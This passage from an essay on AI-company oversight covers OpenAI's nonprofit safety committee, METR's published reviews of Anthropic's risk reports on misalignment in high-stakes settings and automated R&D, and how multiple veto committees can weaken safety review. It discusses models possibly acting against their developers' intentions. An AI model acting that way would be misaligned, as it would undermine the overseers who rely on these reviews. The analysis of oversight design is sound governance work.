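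When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more hopeful, telling LAist that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. Kolter's later testimony about delays partly supports Bartlett's view and is the kind of evidence Weissman had found lacking.

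The Attorneys General foresaw the problem of overlap and required a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, within a year of the October 2025 restructuring. After the campaigners complained that OpenAI had not named one, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the safety committee and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. This seems to meet Delaware's condition. California's wording refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which, read strictly, might mean someone already serving in 2025, but the appointment clearly fits the purpose.

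Christiano's arrival matters for what the committee knows as well as for its independence. As an alignment researcher, he is better placed than most directors to notice what a safety briefing leaves out, but adding one director does not solve the committee's staffing problem.

Outsiders appointed to a review body know less about the product and need longer to understand it. The people who know most about advanced AI have usually worked for one of a few companies or have friends who work there. An appointer who excludes everyone with such ties may end up with members who cannot follow the evidence.

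### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

Anthropic has tried another way of getting an independent judgment, by letting METR, an outside organisation, review its case for safety and publish the result. METR has no vote on any release, but it can say publicly whether it believes the company's argument.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. METR published its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences between them, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

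A second review, in October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions where the stakes are high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

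Anthropic had already agreed to wider access for later reviews. On 15 October, five days before this review came out, it announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). According to the article's headline, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

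Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that they cannot check the argument.

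On the same day, 5 November, METR published a more pointed verdict in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's review prompted the statement, but Anthropic had now publicly answered a contested question.

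SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that none of this amounts to real oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed such ties and has said that it shares a research centre with some AI laboratory employees. On its website, METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

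Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority to keep asking questions after the company loses patience. The charge that METR is too close to be critical fits the record less well, because METR found fault with Anthropic's reports in three reviews it published in 2026. The real test will come if METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to release. It could say so, if the redactions allowed, but nobody at Anthropic would have to act on it.

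The four best-documented designs each lack something:

| Rule | OpenAI's board committee | Chinese ethics committees | DeepMind Health's panel | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work waits for approval | Approval right in an unpublished contract | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline | None public | Normally 30 days | Annual report | None known |
| Written reasons | None public | For refusals | Published reports | Published reviews, with redactions |
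| Can look beyond what others refer to it | Yes, with power to order safeguards | Reviews approved work again, normally within a year | Yes, across the health business | Broad internal access since October 2026 |
| Staff and money | Company must provide them; no dedicated staff known | Organisation must provide them | Budget from DeepMind | Own staff; companies have supplied model access |
| Who chooses the members | The nonprofit's board | The organisation | DeepMind | METR, but Anthropic grants the access |

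### Can there be too many vetoes?

A company that adopted all of these rules in several committees at once might make fewer decisions than before. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls people whose agreement is needed for a change "veto players", and argues that existing policy becomes harder to change as they grow in number and disagree more. Having several committees also spreads responsibility, so if five of them approve a model that goes on to cause harm, each can say it relied on the other four.

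Extra reviewers can make a dangerous release more likely. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, has pointed out that guards may become less careful when they know that others are on duty. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. The company replaces this person with three reviewers, each with a veto. Because each relies on the others, each catches only 40% of dangerous models, while still wrongly blocking 5% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, the three together catch 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, of dangerous models, slightly fewer than the one reviewer did. They also wrongly block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of safe ones.

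The three committees would have caught more than 99% of dangerous models if they had all stayed careful, assuming they worked from different evidence. Committees that read the same Capabilities Report tend to miss the same things, so adding a second source of evidence usually helps more than giving a second committee a veto.

The objection is therefore a good argument against adding committees, but a weaker one against most of the rules above. A deadline speeds up a decision, written reasons show who made it, and a budget helps a body finish its work. None of these rules requires a new veto. A company could require one body's approval for a major release, make one executive answer that body's objections, and let everyone else advise.

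The effect of an approval rule also depends on whether approval is needed to start work or to stop it. If three executives have to agree before anyone can stop a risky test, disagreement among them keeps the test running. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had several chances to halt the evaluation and did not. A company could require approval to start dangerous work but let any one of several people pause it. The pause would end after two days unless a named executive extended it and explained why. Some pauses would be mistakes, but each of those would delay testing by at most two days, and the executive would have to decide whether the person who called the pause had been right.
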